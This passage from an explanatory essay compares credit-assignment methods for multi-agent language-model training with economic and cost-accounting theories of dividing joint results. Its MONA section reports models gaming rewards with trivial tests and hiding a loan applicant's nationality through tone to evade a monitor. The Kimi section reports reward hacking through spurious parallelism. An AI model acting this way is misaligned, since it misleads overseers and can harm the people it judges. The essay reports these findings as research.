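where *G* is the joint result, *a*ᵢ is what unit *i* did and *c*ᵢ is a fixed default, such as doing nothing. The unit's action affects only the first term. Any change in that action therefore changes *D*ᵢ and *G* by exactly the same amount, so the reward meets even the strict "factored" version of the alignment condition.

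When the six drivers split evenly between the two routes, their delays total 498. If one driver stayed at home, the other five would have a total delay of 393, so that driver adds 105. Switching to the link road cuts the driver's own delay by 2 but raises the total to 524, so the driver then adds 131. A driver rewarded for keeping this added delay low stays on the old route.

Giving every unit *G* as its reward is also aligned, but the difference reward is usually much less noisy. If *G* is the sum of 100 independent contributions, each with a standard deviation of 1, then *G* has a standard deviation of 10, while each unit's difference reward has a standard deviation of 1. Ben-Gal and Tong similarly prove that, for language models, subtracting any baseline that ignores the agent's own output leaves the expected training update unchanged. A contribution signal of this kind can therefore help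 only by reducing noise. In their experiments with nine agents, the agents learned faster from such a signal than from a shared reward, but with three agents they couldn't tell the methods apart.

Calculating a difference reward means knowing what would have happened under the default. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster and colleagues, 2018) avoids extra runs by training a critic, a model that predicts the joint result of any combination of actions. This method, COMA, replaces the fixed default with the unit's usual behaviour:

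advantage = *Q*(actual actions) − Σ over alternatives *a*′ of π(*a*′) × *Q*(*a*′, the other units' actual actions)

Here *Q* is the critic's prediction and π(*a*′) is the probability that the unit would choose *a*′. Suppose a unit in a battle game attacks 75% of the time and retreats otherwise, and the critic predicts a team score of 8 if it attacks and 4 if it retreats. The baseline is 7, so attacking earns +1 and retreating earns −3. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in StarCraft, where each unit has a short list of possible actions. A language model can write far too many messages for anyone to list.

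### Removing a helper

In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) work with a pair of language models. A Thinker reasons about a mathematics problem, and a Solver reads the reasoning and writes the answer. The method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer alone, and credits the Thinker with the team's result minus the Solver's solo result.

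| Team's answer | Solver's answer alone | Shared reward | Thinker's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | +1 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

This test takes one extra solo run for every team run. It doesn't work for the Solver, because removing the Solver would leave no answer. The Solver's reward mixes the team and solo results, with more weight on the team result if the Thinker has usually helped.

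Li and colleagues compared CCPO with a shared reward on four models, using the group comparison described earlier, which AI researchers call GRPO. CCPO raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. Other results were mixed. On one set of competition problems, three models gained 10 points or more and the fourth lost 12.5. Each result comes from a single run, and the shared-reward models were not given extra computation to match what CCPO used.

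It is also unclear whether the Thinker's credit caused the gains. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo result doesn't change the expected direction of training, and that it reduces noise if the solo result is a better baseline than zero. But GRPO already subtracts the group's mean from a shared reward, so zero was not the baseline in the experiment. The Solver's reward also changed, which could explain some of the improvement.

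*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, which extends the idea to a planner that delegates to several workers. The trainer hides one worker's output at a time and checks whether the planner still reaches the right answer. It adds the difference that output made to the worker's shared reward, weighting the two equally, and includes a small reward for valid tool calls. The planner gets a share of its workers' average positive credit.

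SHARP is named after the Shapley value, but it compares only the full team with the team minus one worker. A true Shapley value for ten agents could require results for 1,024 groups. Even the simpler version nearly doubled training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch. Accuracy on questions that require several facts rose from 47.00% to 50.76%, a gain of seven or eight correct answers on a test of only 200 questions. The trained system also used about 9% fewer tokens per question, which would offset some of the extra training computation if the system were widely used.

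### Replacing one message

In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replace a single message instead of removing an agent. Their method, C3, returns to the point just before the message, has the same model write several alternatives, and continues the run from each. An alternative's advantage is its average result minus the average result of the others.

Suppose an agent writes four possible plans and the rest of the team tries each one four times.

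| Plan | Successes | Average result | Average of the other plans | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 | +0.67 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.33 |
| D | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.33 |

The comparison is fair only if the trainer can restore everything that affects the rest of the run. C3 then needs no critic to estimate what would have happened. When Chen and colleagues trained a critic on the same runs, its rankings of alternative messages had a correlation of 0.29 with rankings based on 16 fresh continuations. The correlation for C3's rankings, from four continuations each, was 0.69.

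In training, C3 needed no more runs than the methods it was compared with. Chen and colleagues gave each method eight runs per problem on a team of two agents, a Reasoner that plans and an Actor that answers. C3 used two plans with four answers each, so the team wrote 10 messages per problem, compared with 16 for eight separate runs. This reduction depends on sharing runs between the two agents. Testing four alternatives four times each at every point in a chain of ten agents would take 160 continuations.

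C3 scored 82.8% on MATH500, averaged over five training runs, compared with 74.5% for a method that gave both agents the same score. This gain is much larger than CCPO's, but messages were limited to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048, the model scored 88.5% before training and 89.5% after training with C3. Much of the gain at 512 tokens may therefore have come from learning to answer briefly.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether C3 ranks the same alternatives consistently when it uses different continuations. For the first message, the correlation between two sets of rankings was 0.64 in a two-agent chain and 0.01 in a ten-agent chain. The first agent in the longer chain only restated the problem, so its choice of words made almost no difference to the answer. More continuations would reduce the noise, but there was little credit to assign to that message.

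### The choice of default

A unit's marginal contribution depends on what would replace it. The same factory is worth 4,900 to the company if there is no outside supplier and 1,300 if there is a supplier charging 60. Zhang notes more generally that a different reference action defines a different quantity, so a credit figure means little unless the developer states the reference.

The choice of default can even change the sign of a unit's credit. Suppose a team succeeds 70% of the time with a particular report from a subagent. Without any report, the orchestrator does the search itself and the team succeeds 60% of the time. With the subagent's typical report, the team succeeds 80% of the time. The report then earns +0.1 if the default is no report, and −0.1 if the default is a typical report.

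The choice of default matters less for guiding a unit than it seems, because it only adds the same constant to every action the unit could take at that point. But the constants differ between agents, which distorts comparisons of their worth. Chen and colleagues measured the effect by removing the first agent's message in 150 mathematics problems. In the 52 problems they examined closely, where the message strongly influenced the answer and some alternatives did better than others, a typical message raised the success rate by an average of only 2 percentage points over no message. The difference ranged from −8 to +19 points for the middle half of these problems, although some of that spread is probably chance.

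Using a unit's typical behaviour as the default also makes the unit's credit average zero, whether it is an excellent subagent or a useless one, because on average it does as well as it typically does. C3 and COMA can therefore teach an agent which messages or actions to choose, but a developer can't use their average credits to decide which agents to keep. A developer can use CCPO's credits for that, because CCPO compares the result with what happens when the Thinker is missing.

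### Units that back each other up

Suppose two subagents independently find the same correct fact, and the orchestrator needs it only once. Removing either subagent doesn't change the result, so each has a marginal contribution of zero. In an example from Ben-Gal and Tong, a router uses one agent's answer 80% of the time and a second agent's the rest of the time. If both answers are right, the first agent's marginal contribution is zero, even though the system usually uses its answer.

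The system would lose nothing if only one of the subagents were removed, so zero correctly measures each one's marginal contribution. But if a developer removes every subagent with zero credit, the system loses the fact altogether. A company could make the same mistake by closing two factories because each could cover for the other.

Backup also hides harm. *MeClear* (2026), which concerns the stored memories that agents consult during long tasks, includes a proof for a group of *r* memories that cause the same total damage, Δ, whether one or all of them are present. Deleting any one leaves the damage in place, so each appears harmless. The Shapley value assigns each memory −Δ/*r*, because each is equally likely to be the first to cause the damage. The same would apply to two subagents that return the same misleading report. A trainer who removed them one at a time would find no reason to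 correct either.

This blind spot may affect many of the zero credits. In SHARP's trained system, about 13% of calls to workers had positive credit, 4% had negative credit, and the remaining 83% appeared to make no difference. Some of the 83% were probably useless, but others may have duplicated something useful or harmful, and removing one worker at a time can't distinguish these cases.

Calculating Shapley values in full takes much more computation because it requires running every group of agents. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) try to avoid these extra runs by having a language model trace which agents' statements support the final answer in a single run. They then calculate Shapley values from those links. In a three-agent medical test, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than running every group,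 and its ranking had a correlation of 0.814 with the full calculation. But the method relies on a model's judgment of which statements mattered. In more complex teams, they also found cases where an agent with a small contribution by this measure caused a large loss when it failed.

Shapley values also reward duplicate work. If one agent finds an answer worth 1 and another independently does the same work, symmetry gives them half each. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* argues that an agent gains almost nothing by duplicating another's work, but that is true of the marginal contribution, not the Shapley value. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves the same equal split for repeated attempts that follow one line of reasoning, and presents it as an advantage because removing one attempt at a time can undervalue what they found. The equal split is useful when a developer wants to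 know where a result came from, but in training it rewards the second agent for work the team already had.

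## The view that only the joint result should be rewarded, with judgement for the parts

Neither marginal contributions nor Shapley values handles duplicated work well, and supporters of the joint-result view see this as a reason to stop dividing the reward. They argue that when units depend on each other, any formula for rewarding them separately will reward something the organization doesn't need. They think a company should instead pay people based on the joint result and let supervisors who know the work judge each unit's contribution.

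Holmström, the economist behind the informativeness principle, came to share much of this distrust. His *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016) describes his first job at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories, which wanted to plan its investments with one huge linear program. The people who supplied the data wanted to know which numbers would win funds for their own factories. Holmström gave up on the model and suggested charging factories for their borrowing at a partly market-based price, but that also failed. He now argues that strong financial incentives inside companies can be very dysfunctional and are typically best avoided. His example is the US bank Wells Fargo, where some managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses.

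### When a bonus moves effort to the wrong task

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why a bonus can do harm even when it rewards useful work. A bonus makes people work harder, but it also changes how they divide their attention among tasks. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't cover.

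Suppose an engineer willingly works 10 hours a week on a project for a fixed salary, spending *x* hours on one division's product and *y* hours helping a sister division. The company gains *x* × *y* because the project needs both, but headquarters can measure only *x*. On a fixed salary, the engineer doesn't mind how the hours are split and follows an instruction to divide them evenly, so the company gains 25. If headquarters adds even a tiny bonus for each hour of *x*, the engineer earns the most by spending no time on *y*, and the company gains nothing.

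Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in cases like this one, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people do some work without a bonus, and that an hour spent on either task is equally tiring. If the two tasks compete less directly, some bonus is usually worth paying. Leaving risk aside, their formula for the best bonus per hour of measured work comes to

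bonus = *B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the company of one more hour of measured and unmeasured work, and *d* is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra measured hour displaces. If *B*₁ is 10, *B*₂ is 8 and *d* is one half, the best bonus is 6. If *B*₂ is 20, it is zero. If doing one task makes the other easier, *d* is negative and the bonus should be higher than 10.

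Under the formula, the case for weak incentives depends on the work. Divisions that barely affect each other have a small *d* × *B*₂, so paying each for its own results does little harm. The danger is greatest where people can help other units in ways nobody can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn against rewarding individual projects when the same people also contribute to a team effort.

The way fast-food chains reward the people who run their restaurants fits the theory. At the time of the paper, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that franchisees own the long-term value of the business, so strong rewards for current sales don't lead them to neglect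 it. An employed manager with the same rewards might let the restaurant run down. But franchisees and employed managers may also be different kinds of people, so the pattern doesn't prove the explanation.

A company can sometimes avoid the problem by redesigning jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the company should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with a strong bonus, and the remaining tasks to another, with weaker incentives. This works only if the tasks can be separated. One engineer could build the product while another helped the sister division, but not if only the builder knew enough to help.

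### Why a team that shares its output works too little

Paying everyone on the joint result removes the reason to neglect other units, but it introduces free riding. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that when team members divide exactly what they produce and can't observe each other's effort, no rule for sharing the output can sustain efficient effort, because at least one member would gain by working less.

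Border gives a short proof in *Moral hazard in teams*. Members work efficiently only if each receives the full value of any extra output their effort produces. But the members' shares of each extra unit add up to one, so they can't all receive the whole unit.

Suppose ten workers produce an output equal to their total effort, and an effort of *e* is as much of a burden to a worker as losing *e*²/2 units of output. A worker who kept everything they produced would choose an effort of 1, because beyond that point the added burden exceeds the added output. If the workers share the output equally, each receives only a tenth of any extra output and chooses an effort of 0.1.

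| | Effort per worker | Total output | Total cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient effort | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Equal shares | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Unequal shares don't help. Each worker's effort equals that worker's share, so total effort is always 1, and the cost of providing it is lowest when the shares are equal.

Holmstrom's solution is to bring in an owner who can keep part of the output. *Holmstrom (1999)*, a set of notes on a later paper, gives a version of the rule. In the example, the ten workers split the output equally if it reaches 10. If it falls short, each worker's pay drops by the full shortfall. A worker who reduced effort by 0.1 would therefore lose 0.1 in pay, the same amount the team lost in output, so each worker chooses an effort of 1. If one worker did reduce effort by 0.1, all ten would lose 0.1, so total pay would fall to 9 while output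 fell to 9.9, and the owner would keep the other 0.9.

Holmstrom sees this as one reason companies with separate owners have an advantage over partnerships. But the rule is hard to enforce. After a shortfall, the workers would all prefer to renegotiate and share the 9.9. The owner also earns more when the team fails, and could profit by paying one worker to slack off.

The result also depends on how people feel about risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, shows that a team of risk-averse workers can sometimes reach efficient effort without an outside owner. One contract that achieves this, which Rasmusen calls a "massacre" contract, punishes all but one of the workers when output is low. Few companies seem likely to adopt it.

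### Giving every component the whole reward

Holmstrom's limit applies because the workers are dividing a fixed amount of output. If ten workers produce output worth 10, a company would have to pay out 100 to give each of them its full value. A training reward is only a number, so if ten subagents produce a result worth 10, a trainer can give each of them a reward of 10.

Free riding in Holmstrom's sense also requires that each agent lose something by making an effort. A subagent loses nothing unless the trainer adds a penalty, such as one for using many tokens. If the joint result includes any such penalties, rewarding every component with the full joint result keeps their rewards aligned.

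The remaining problem is noise, which dilutes a shared reward over long runs. Zhang calls this "credit diffusion under uniform credit".

In a simple model, the number of runs needed to detect one decision's effect on the joint score grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Suppose each of *N* decisions independently adds 1 to the final score or subtracts 1, with equal probability. The score then has a standard deviation of √*N*, while changing one decision from bad to good raises it by only 2. For that difference to equal two standard errors, the trainer needs about 4*N* runs. That is 40 runs for 10 decisions and 6,000 for the 1,500 steps that Moonshot reports for Kimi K2.5. Zhang reports that its successor, K2.6, can coordinate 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. At that number of steps, the trainer would need 16,000 runs.

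This calculation probably overstates the number of runs a real system needs, because every run provides evidence about all its decisions at once, and the same model makes similar decisions many times. But decisions interact, so a choice that helps in one run may hurt in another.

Averaging over more runs reduces the noise in a shared reward, which on average still rises when the joint result improves. More runs would not correct the errors that divisional profit creates. At Horizon Petroleum, for example, the refinery saves money by buying the wrong oil every time. The choice between a shared reward and a local one therefore depends partly on whether it is easier to add computation or to find a local reward without such errors.

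### When supervisors judge the parts

Companies can't repeat a year thousands of times to average out the noise, so supporters of this view rely on supervisors' judgement. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) studies how to combine that judgement with an objective measure. Their earlier working paper describes Lincoln Electric, a welding-equipment maker that paid workers for each piece they made. In a typical year, however, half of a worker's pay came from a bonus based on management's judgement of qualities such as cooperation, innovation and dependability.

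In their model, a supervisor can see a worker's contribution but can't prove it in court. A bonus based on the supervisor's judgement is therefore a promise that the company can break. The company keeps its promise only if losing the workers' trust would cost more than the bonus.

Suppose a bonus of 400, based on judgement, leads to work that earns the company 100 a year after pay. If the company refuses to pay the bonus, workers stop trusting it, and it must rely on the objective measure alone from then on. The company discounts future profits at 8% a year.

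| Objective measure | Yearly profit using the measure alone | Future loss from breaking the promise | Does the company pay the 400? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 60 | (100 − 60) / 0.08 = 500 | Yes |
| Better | 80 | (100 − 80) / 0.08 = 250 | No |

With a better objective measure, the company loses less by breaking its promise to pay a bonus based on judgement. Workers can foresee this, so the company must promise a smaller bonus or none. Baker and colleagues show that a sufficiently good objective measure can rule out every such bonus, even one that would have produced ideal effort.

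Objective measures and judged bonuses can also support each other, and sometimes they are profitable only in combination. The objective measure makes the relationship more valuable, so the company has more to lose by breaking its promise to pay the bonus. Better measurement can therefore either support or undermine judged bonuses, depending on how well the company could manage without the workers' trust.

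In their main analysis, Baker and colleagues assume that supervisors judge contributions accurately, though they find that the main results hold with some error. Ittner, Larcker and Meyer (2003), in *Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures*, studied a large bank that let supervisors decide how much each measure on a balanced scorecard counted towards branch managers' bonuses. The scorecard combined financial results with measures such as customer satisfaction. Supervisors gave most of the weight to financial results. They ignored some measures that predicted future profits, used others that didn't, and changed their criteria from quarter to quarter. Branch managers complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually based bonuses on revenue alone. This is only one bank, but it shows that supervisors who are free to use better information may not use it.

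### Training only the orchestrator

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a way to reward the joint result without working out what each subagent contributed. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The subagents were copies of earlier versions of the model, frozen so that training didn't change them. The orchestrator treated their reports as outside information, like search results.

The Kimi Team's reason was that the final answer doesn't show which subagents worked well. They also wanted to avoid the instability that training everything together had caused. To save computation, they trained the orchestrator first with small subagents and then with larger ones.

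Freezing the subagents should also reduce noise, because the score then trains only the orchestrator, which makes far fewer decisions than the whole system. In the BrowseComp tests in Moonshot's Kimi announcement, the orchestrator could take at most 15 steps, while each subagent could take up to 100.

The orchestrator's reward had three terms:

reward = *λ*₁ × parallel reward + *λ*₂ × finish reward + outcome reward

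The outcome reward measures the success and quality of the final answer. The parallel reward rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, because an orchestrator that delegates badly at first may learn to do everything itself, which the Kimi Team call "serial collapse". But an orchestrator can earn the parallel reward by starting many subagents for no good reason, a form of reward hacking they call "spurious parallelism". The finish reward counters this by rewarding the orchestrator for the share of subtasks that subagents complete.

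The table gives invented numbers for an orchestrator early in training, when *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are both 0.2.

| Behaviour | Outcome reward | Parallel reward | Finish reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Divides the task sensibly | 0.50 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| Gives subagents pointless work they can't finish | 0.45 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| Gives subagents trivial work | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |

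If only the outcome were rewarded, the orchestrator would do all the work itself and never practise delegating. The extra terms make a sensible division the best choice, but trivial subtasks score almost as well because subagents always finish them, so both terms can misassign credit. Moonshot gradually reduced *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to zero during training, so only the outcome counted by the end. The orchestrator no longer needs the extra rewards if it has by then learned to delegate well enough to succeed more than 60% of the time.

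Moonshot also limited how long a run could take, counting only the slowest subagent at each stage. If an orchestrator uses one step to start three subagents, which take 10, 10 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41 steps. If it divides the same 60 steps of work evenly, the stage counts as 21. Starting more subagents therefore helps only if it shortens the longest part of the work.

The Kimi Team compared the trained system, called Agent Swarm, with K2.5 working as a single agent.

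| Test | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (difficult web research) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (gathering many facts) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, Agent Swarm also reached the same performance 3 to 4.5 times faster. These results show that the orchestrator learned to delegate usefully, but a single agent achieved much of the gain on BrowseComp without delegating. It discarded old material when its working text grew too long, and scored 74.9, 3.5 points below Agent Swarm. Moonshot also designed its own test around tasks that suit parallel work.

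None of these comparisons shows whether training the subagents too, with shared or divided rewards, would have worked better. A frozen subagent that returns misleading reports can't learn to stop, so the orchestrator can only learn to give it clearer instructions or check its work.

### Approving a step without rewarding its consequences

A shared final reward also encourages early steps that make the final score easier to earn, whether or not they improve the work. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose replacing the later reward with an overseer's judgement. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximize its immediate reward plus everything the agent expects to earn afterwards. Under MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", the agent maximizes only

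immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be later. It must not depend on what actually happens after the step.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a language model that first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. An automated judge scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward depended on how many of the tests it passed. Suppose careful and trivial tests both earn an approval of 0.9, and the program passes half of the careful tests and all of the trivial ones.

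| Tests the model writes | Approval | Later reward | Ordinary training | MONA's reward for writing the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because it rewards the model for what they make possible later. MONA withholds that reward, so the model has no reason to prefer trivial tests, even if the overseer doesn't notice that they are trivial.

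The experiment's results fit this reasoning. Across ten training runs of each method, ordinary training earned higher measured rewards but produced programs that did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The set-up was artificial in one respect, because Farquhar and colleagues told the model it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions, so that training had something to improve.

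In a second experiment, a model summarized a loan application and then made a decision from the summary, with a monitor penalizing any mention of the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model from ordinary training avoided the penalty by conveying nationality through tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions, and accuracy was about as high as possible without using nationality.

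This works only if the overseer's approval is independent of the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on how well a frozen copy of the model made decisions from the summary. The model again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because the frozen copy responded to that tone. Freezing one component therefore doesn't stop another from learning to exploit it, which is a risk for any orchestrator that trains with frozen subagents.

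This result also matters for methods such as C3, which score a message by continuing the run and checking the final answer. When the check is reliable, as it usually is for a mathematics problem, its outcome is good evidence of the message's value. But if an agent can fool the check, these methods reward the message that made the deception possible. Relying on an overseer's approval is then safer, if the overseer can judge the step.

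MONA gives up some performance in return. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move in advance, so a program trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time. They intended it for systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate.

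It also does not stop an agent from cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. An agent can gain, too, by making a bad step look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

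## Whether finer measurement brings credit closer to the truth

Supporters of activity-based costing and process rewards expect credit to be more accurate when work is measured in smaller pieces. Some accounting researchers reply that refining only some of the measurements can make the results less accurate. The accounting scholar Arthur Thomas argued that many joint results have no true division that finer measurement could approach.

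### Three errors that can cancel

Three kinds of error can enter when a company uses cost drivers to charge pools of overhead to products:

- Aggregation error arises when one pool mixes costs that products use in different proportions, such as set-ups and inspections.
- Specification error arises when the driver doesn't match what causes the cost, as when a company charges for inspections by labour hours.
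- Measurement error arises when someone records the wrong amounts, such as the hours an inspector spent on each product.

Datar and Gupta (1994), in *Aggregation, Specification and Measurement Errors in Product Costing*, show that reducing one of these types of error can increase another. Adding cost pools and improving some of the cost drivers can increase aggregation and specification errors. Even when these changes reduce those errors, the finer system needs more figures, and measurement errors in those figures can outweigh the gain.

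Suppose a factory spends 40,000 on set-ups and 40,000 on inspections, and its products A and B use equal labour hours. B is made in small batches and needs 80% of the set-ups. A is a safety part and needs 80% of the inspections. Each product therefore causes 40,000 of overhead.

| Costing system | A's overhead | B's overhead | Error for each product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool, charged by labour hours | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
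| Set-ups traced, inspections charged by labour hours | 28,000 | 52,000 | 12,000 |
| Both traced, but staff report A's share of inspections as 60% | 32,000 | 48,000 | 8,000 |
| Both traced correctly | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 |

The single pool gives the right totals by luck. It undercharges B by 12,000 for set-ups and A by 12,000 for inspections, and the two errors cancel. Tracing only the set-ups corrects the first error but not the second, so the totals become wrong even though each part of the calculation is at least as accurate as before.

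If B needed 80% of the inspections as well, both errors would undercharge B. The single pool would undercharge it by 24,000 in total, and tracing the set-ups would halve that error. Whether a partial refinement helps therefore depends on whether the error it removes was offsetting another, and a company can't tell this from its reported costs alone.

### How often refinement helps

Since nobody can observe a real company's true product costs, researchers have simulated companies whose true costs they know. *A Simulation Analysis of Interactions among Errors in Costing Systems* (Labro and Vanhoucke, 2007) simulates two-stage costing systems. The first stage divides resource costs, such as salaries, among activities, and the second charges the cost of those activities to products.

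Labro and Vanhoucke found that partial improvements usually made product costs more accurate. The main exceptions were when activity pools mixed unlike costs and the company also mismeasured how much of each resource went to each activity. Errors in assigning activity costs to products distorted product costs more than errors in assigning resource costs to activities, so they recommend improving the assignment to products first. Errors in activity costs may matter less because most products draw on several activities, so the errors partly cancel out.

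The errors also followed a pattern in which a few expensive products were assigned far too much cost and many cheaper products were each assigned slightly too little. A division that makes a company's most expensive product could therefore look less profitable than it is.

Heidgen, Lengsfeld and Rüdlin (2014) ran a separate simulation of aggregation and measurement errors. They found that the order in which the errors occur can determine whether accuracy falls or partly recovers, and that the interaction between errors can outweigh the direct effect of an error.

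Balakrishnan, Hansen and Labro (2011), in *Evaluating Heuristics Used When Designing Product Costing Systems*, tested common rules of thumb for forming cost pools and choosing cost drivers. Meyer and Schmidt (2024), in *Robust design heuristics for product costing systems*, later rebuilt the model. Each simulated company makes 50 products from 50 resources. The experiment creates 960 companies, which differ in how unequal their resource costs are and how widely their products share resources. It applies 300 costing systems to each company, which gives 288,000 comparisons between true and reported costs.

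More cost pools generally reduced the error, but each additional pool helped less, and 10 to 20 seemed to be enough. Balakrishnan and colleagues also found significant gains from basing a cost driver on several resources instead of only the largest one. But with 8 to 12 pools, a driver based on four or five resources could do better than one that averaged every resource in the pool. Across the systems they tested, reported costs were wrong by an average of 16.8%, and only about 26% of products had a reported cost within 5% of the true one.

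Meyer and Schmidt reproduced most of these findings and then added the costs of supporting each product line and running the facility. The original model has costs that depend on the number of units and the number of batches. With the added costs, a single pool with a simple driver was more accurate than more elaborate systems with two to four pools. When Meyer and Schmidt ranked systems by how much information each required, accuracy fell over the first third of the range, rose over the middle third and rose more slowly over the last third.

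They call this being "stuck in the middle" and attribute it to the loss of offsetting errors. They also found that a more detailed system can divide costs into the wrong categories. In the original model, the best method separated unit costs from batch costs before forming cost pools. With four kinds of cost, a similar two-way split did worse than grouping resources that products used in similar proportions.

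Together the simulations support a modest version of the activity view. A detailed system that fits how costs arise is usually more accurate than a crude one, but a company that starts with one cost pool can't assume that its first few refinements will help. It is unclear how many real companies face this problem, because Meyer and Schmidt took the sizes of the four kinds of cost from a few studies, most of which covered only one company each.

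### Smaller tasks are harder to time

The simulations assume a certain amount of measurement error, but people may also make larger errors when they measure smaller things. *On the determinants of measurement error in time-driven costing* (2008) reports an experiment in which people carried out activities and estimated how long each took. Their estimates were less accurate when the experimenters divided the work into narrower activities. Telling people in advance that they would have to estimate their time reduced the error, especially when the activities were broad or came in a mixed order.

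People also strongly overestimated their time when they answered in minutes instead of percentages. This is a problem for Kaplan and Anderson's time-driven costing, which uses estimates in minutes. In the earlier example, if managers overestimated every set-up time by 25%, the system would charge all 2,500 of the crew's hours to products, including the 500 that were unused.

An agent system avoids this error when measuring how many tokens a step uses, because it can count them exactly. But when a person or model judges what the step contributed, narrower questions may again be harder to answer. Scoring only the steps that a program can check is also a partial refinement. Zhang describes a 2025 method by Wei and colleagues that uses programs to check some turns and a language model to judge the rest. This combination outperformed either kind of score alone. The result fits the warning about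 partial refinement, but an agent's better performance after training isn't direct evidence that each turn's credit was accurate.

### Results with no true division

The simulations also assume that each product has a true cost. Thomas challenged this assumption in studies published in 1969 and 1974. According to the summary in *Financial Cost Allocations* (Callen, 1977), he argued that when assets interact to produce revenue, no single asset causes an identifiable share of it, so every rule for dividing their joint cost is equally justifiable. He called such allocations arbitrary and "incorrigible", meaning that no observation can confirm or refute them.

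Callen illustrates the problem with a company that invests in two projects. Alone, project A would cost 1,000 and project B would cost 500. Together they cost 1,484 and bring in more than they would separately. The company spreads the cost over three years based on expected revenue, which gives a first-year charge of 227. The table shows several ways to divide that charge.

| Rule | Project A | Project B | Total |
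|---|---|---|---|
| Charge each as if it were the only project | 178 | 54 | 232 |
| Treat B as the addition | 178 | 49 | 227 |
| Treat A as the addition | 173 | 54 | 227 |
| Average the two orders | 175.50 | 51.50 | 227 |
| Divide equally | 113.50 | 113.50 | 227 |

The first rule fails because its charges don't add up to 227. The charges under the other four do, and A's charge ranges from 113.50 to 178. Thomas called this spread the "range of ambiguity". More accurate measurement wouldn't narrow it, because all the rules already use exact figures.

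The same problem arises with the factory and the sales division, because any amount from 0 to 1,300 for the factory is consistent with what each could earn alone.

Callen replies that the choice need not be arbitrary if accountants first agree on the conditions a fair rule must meet. A project that doesn't interact with the rest of the company should bear a charge based only on its own costs and revenues. Two projects that don't interact with each other should together bear the sum of their separate charges. Projects with identical costs and revenues should bear identical charges. Only the Shapley value, which averages over the orders, meets all three.

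This gives accountants a principled way to choose a rule, but it doesn't make the result true. No observation could show that they had agreed on the wrong conditions. A rule can also be fair in this sense and still give a division a bad incentive, as the useless search for a cheaper supplier showed.

A better reply is to judge an allocation by the decisions it leads to. The company earns more at a transfer price of 40 than at 80, so headquarters can prefer 40 without deciding how much of the profit the factory really earned.

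The best allocation then depends on the decision, because the price that leads to the right quantity gives the factory no reason to invest. Thomas is right that measurement can't find a single true share in such cases. But some claims about interacting units are still testable. For example, a company can find out how much it saves when it stops making product B, even though no observation can establish B's true share of a joint cost.

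### Rerunning from the same point

AI developers can often test such claims more cheaply, because they can run a task again with one thing changed. Zhang sets out when this works. Let *a* be what an agent did at some point in a run and *a*′ be a stated alternative. The effect of *a* relative to *a*′ is

effect = average of [*R*(run continued after *a*) − *R*(run continued after *a*′)]

where *R* is the final reward and both runs start from the same restored state. Zhang proves that the average difference across such pairs is an unbiased estimate of this effect under three conditions:

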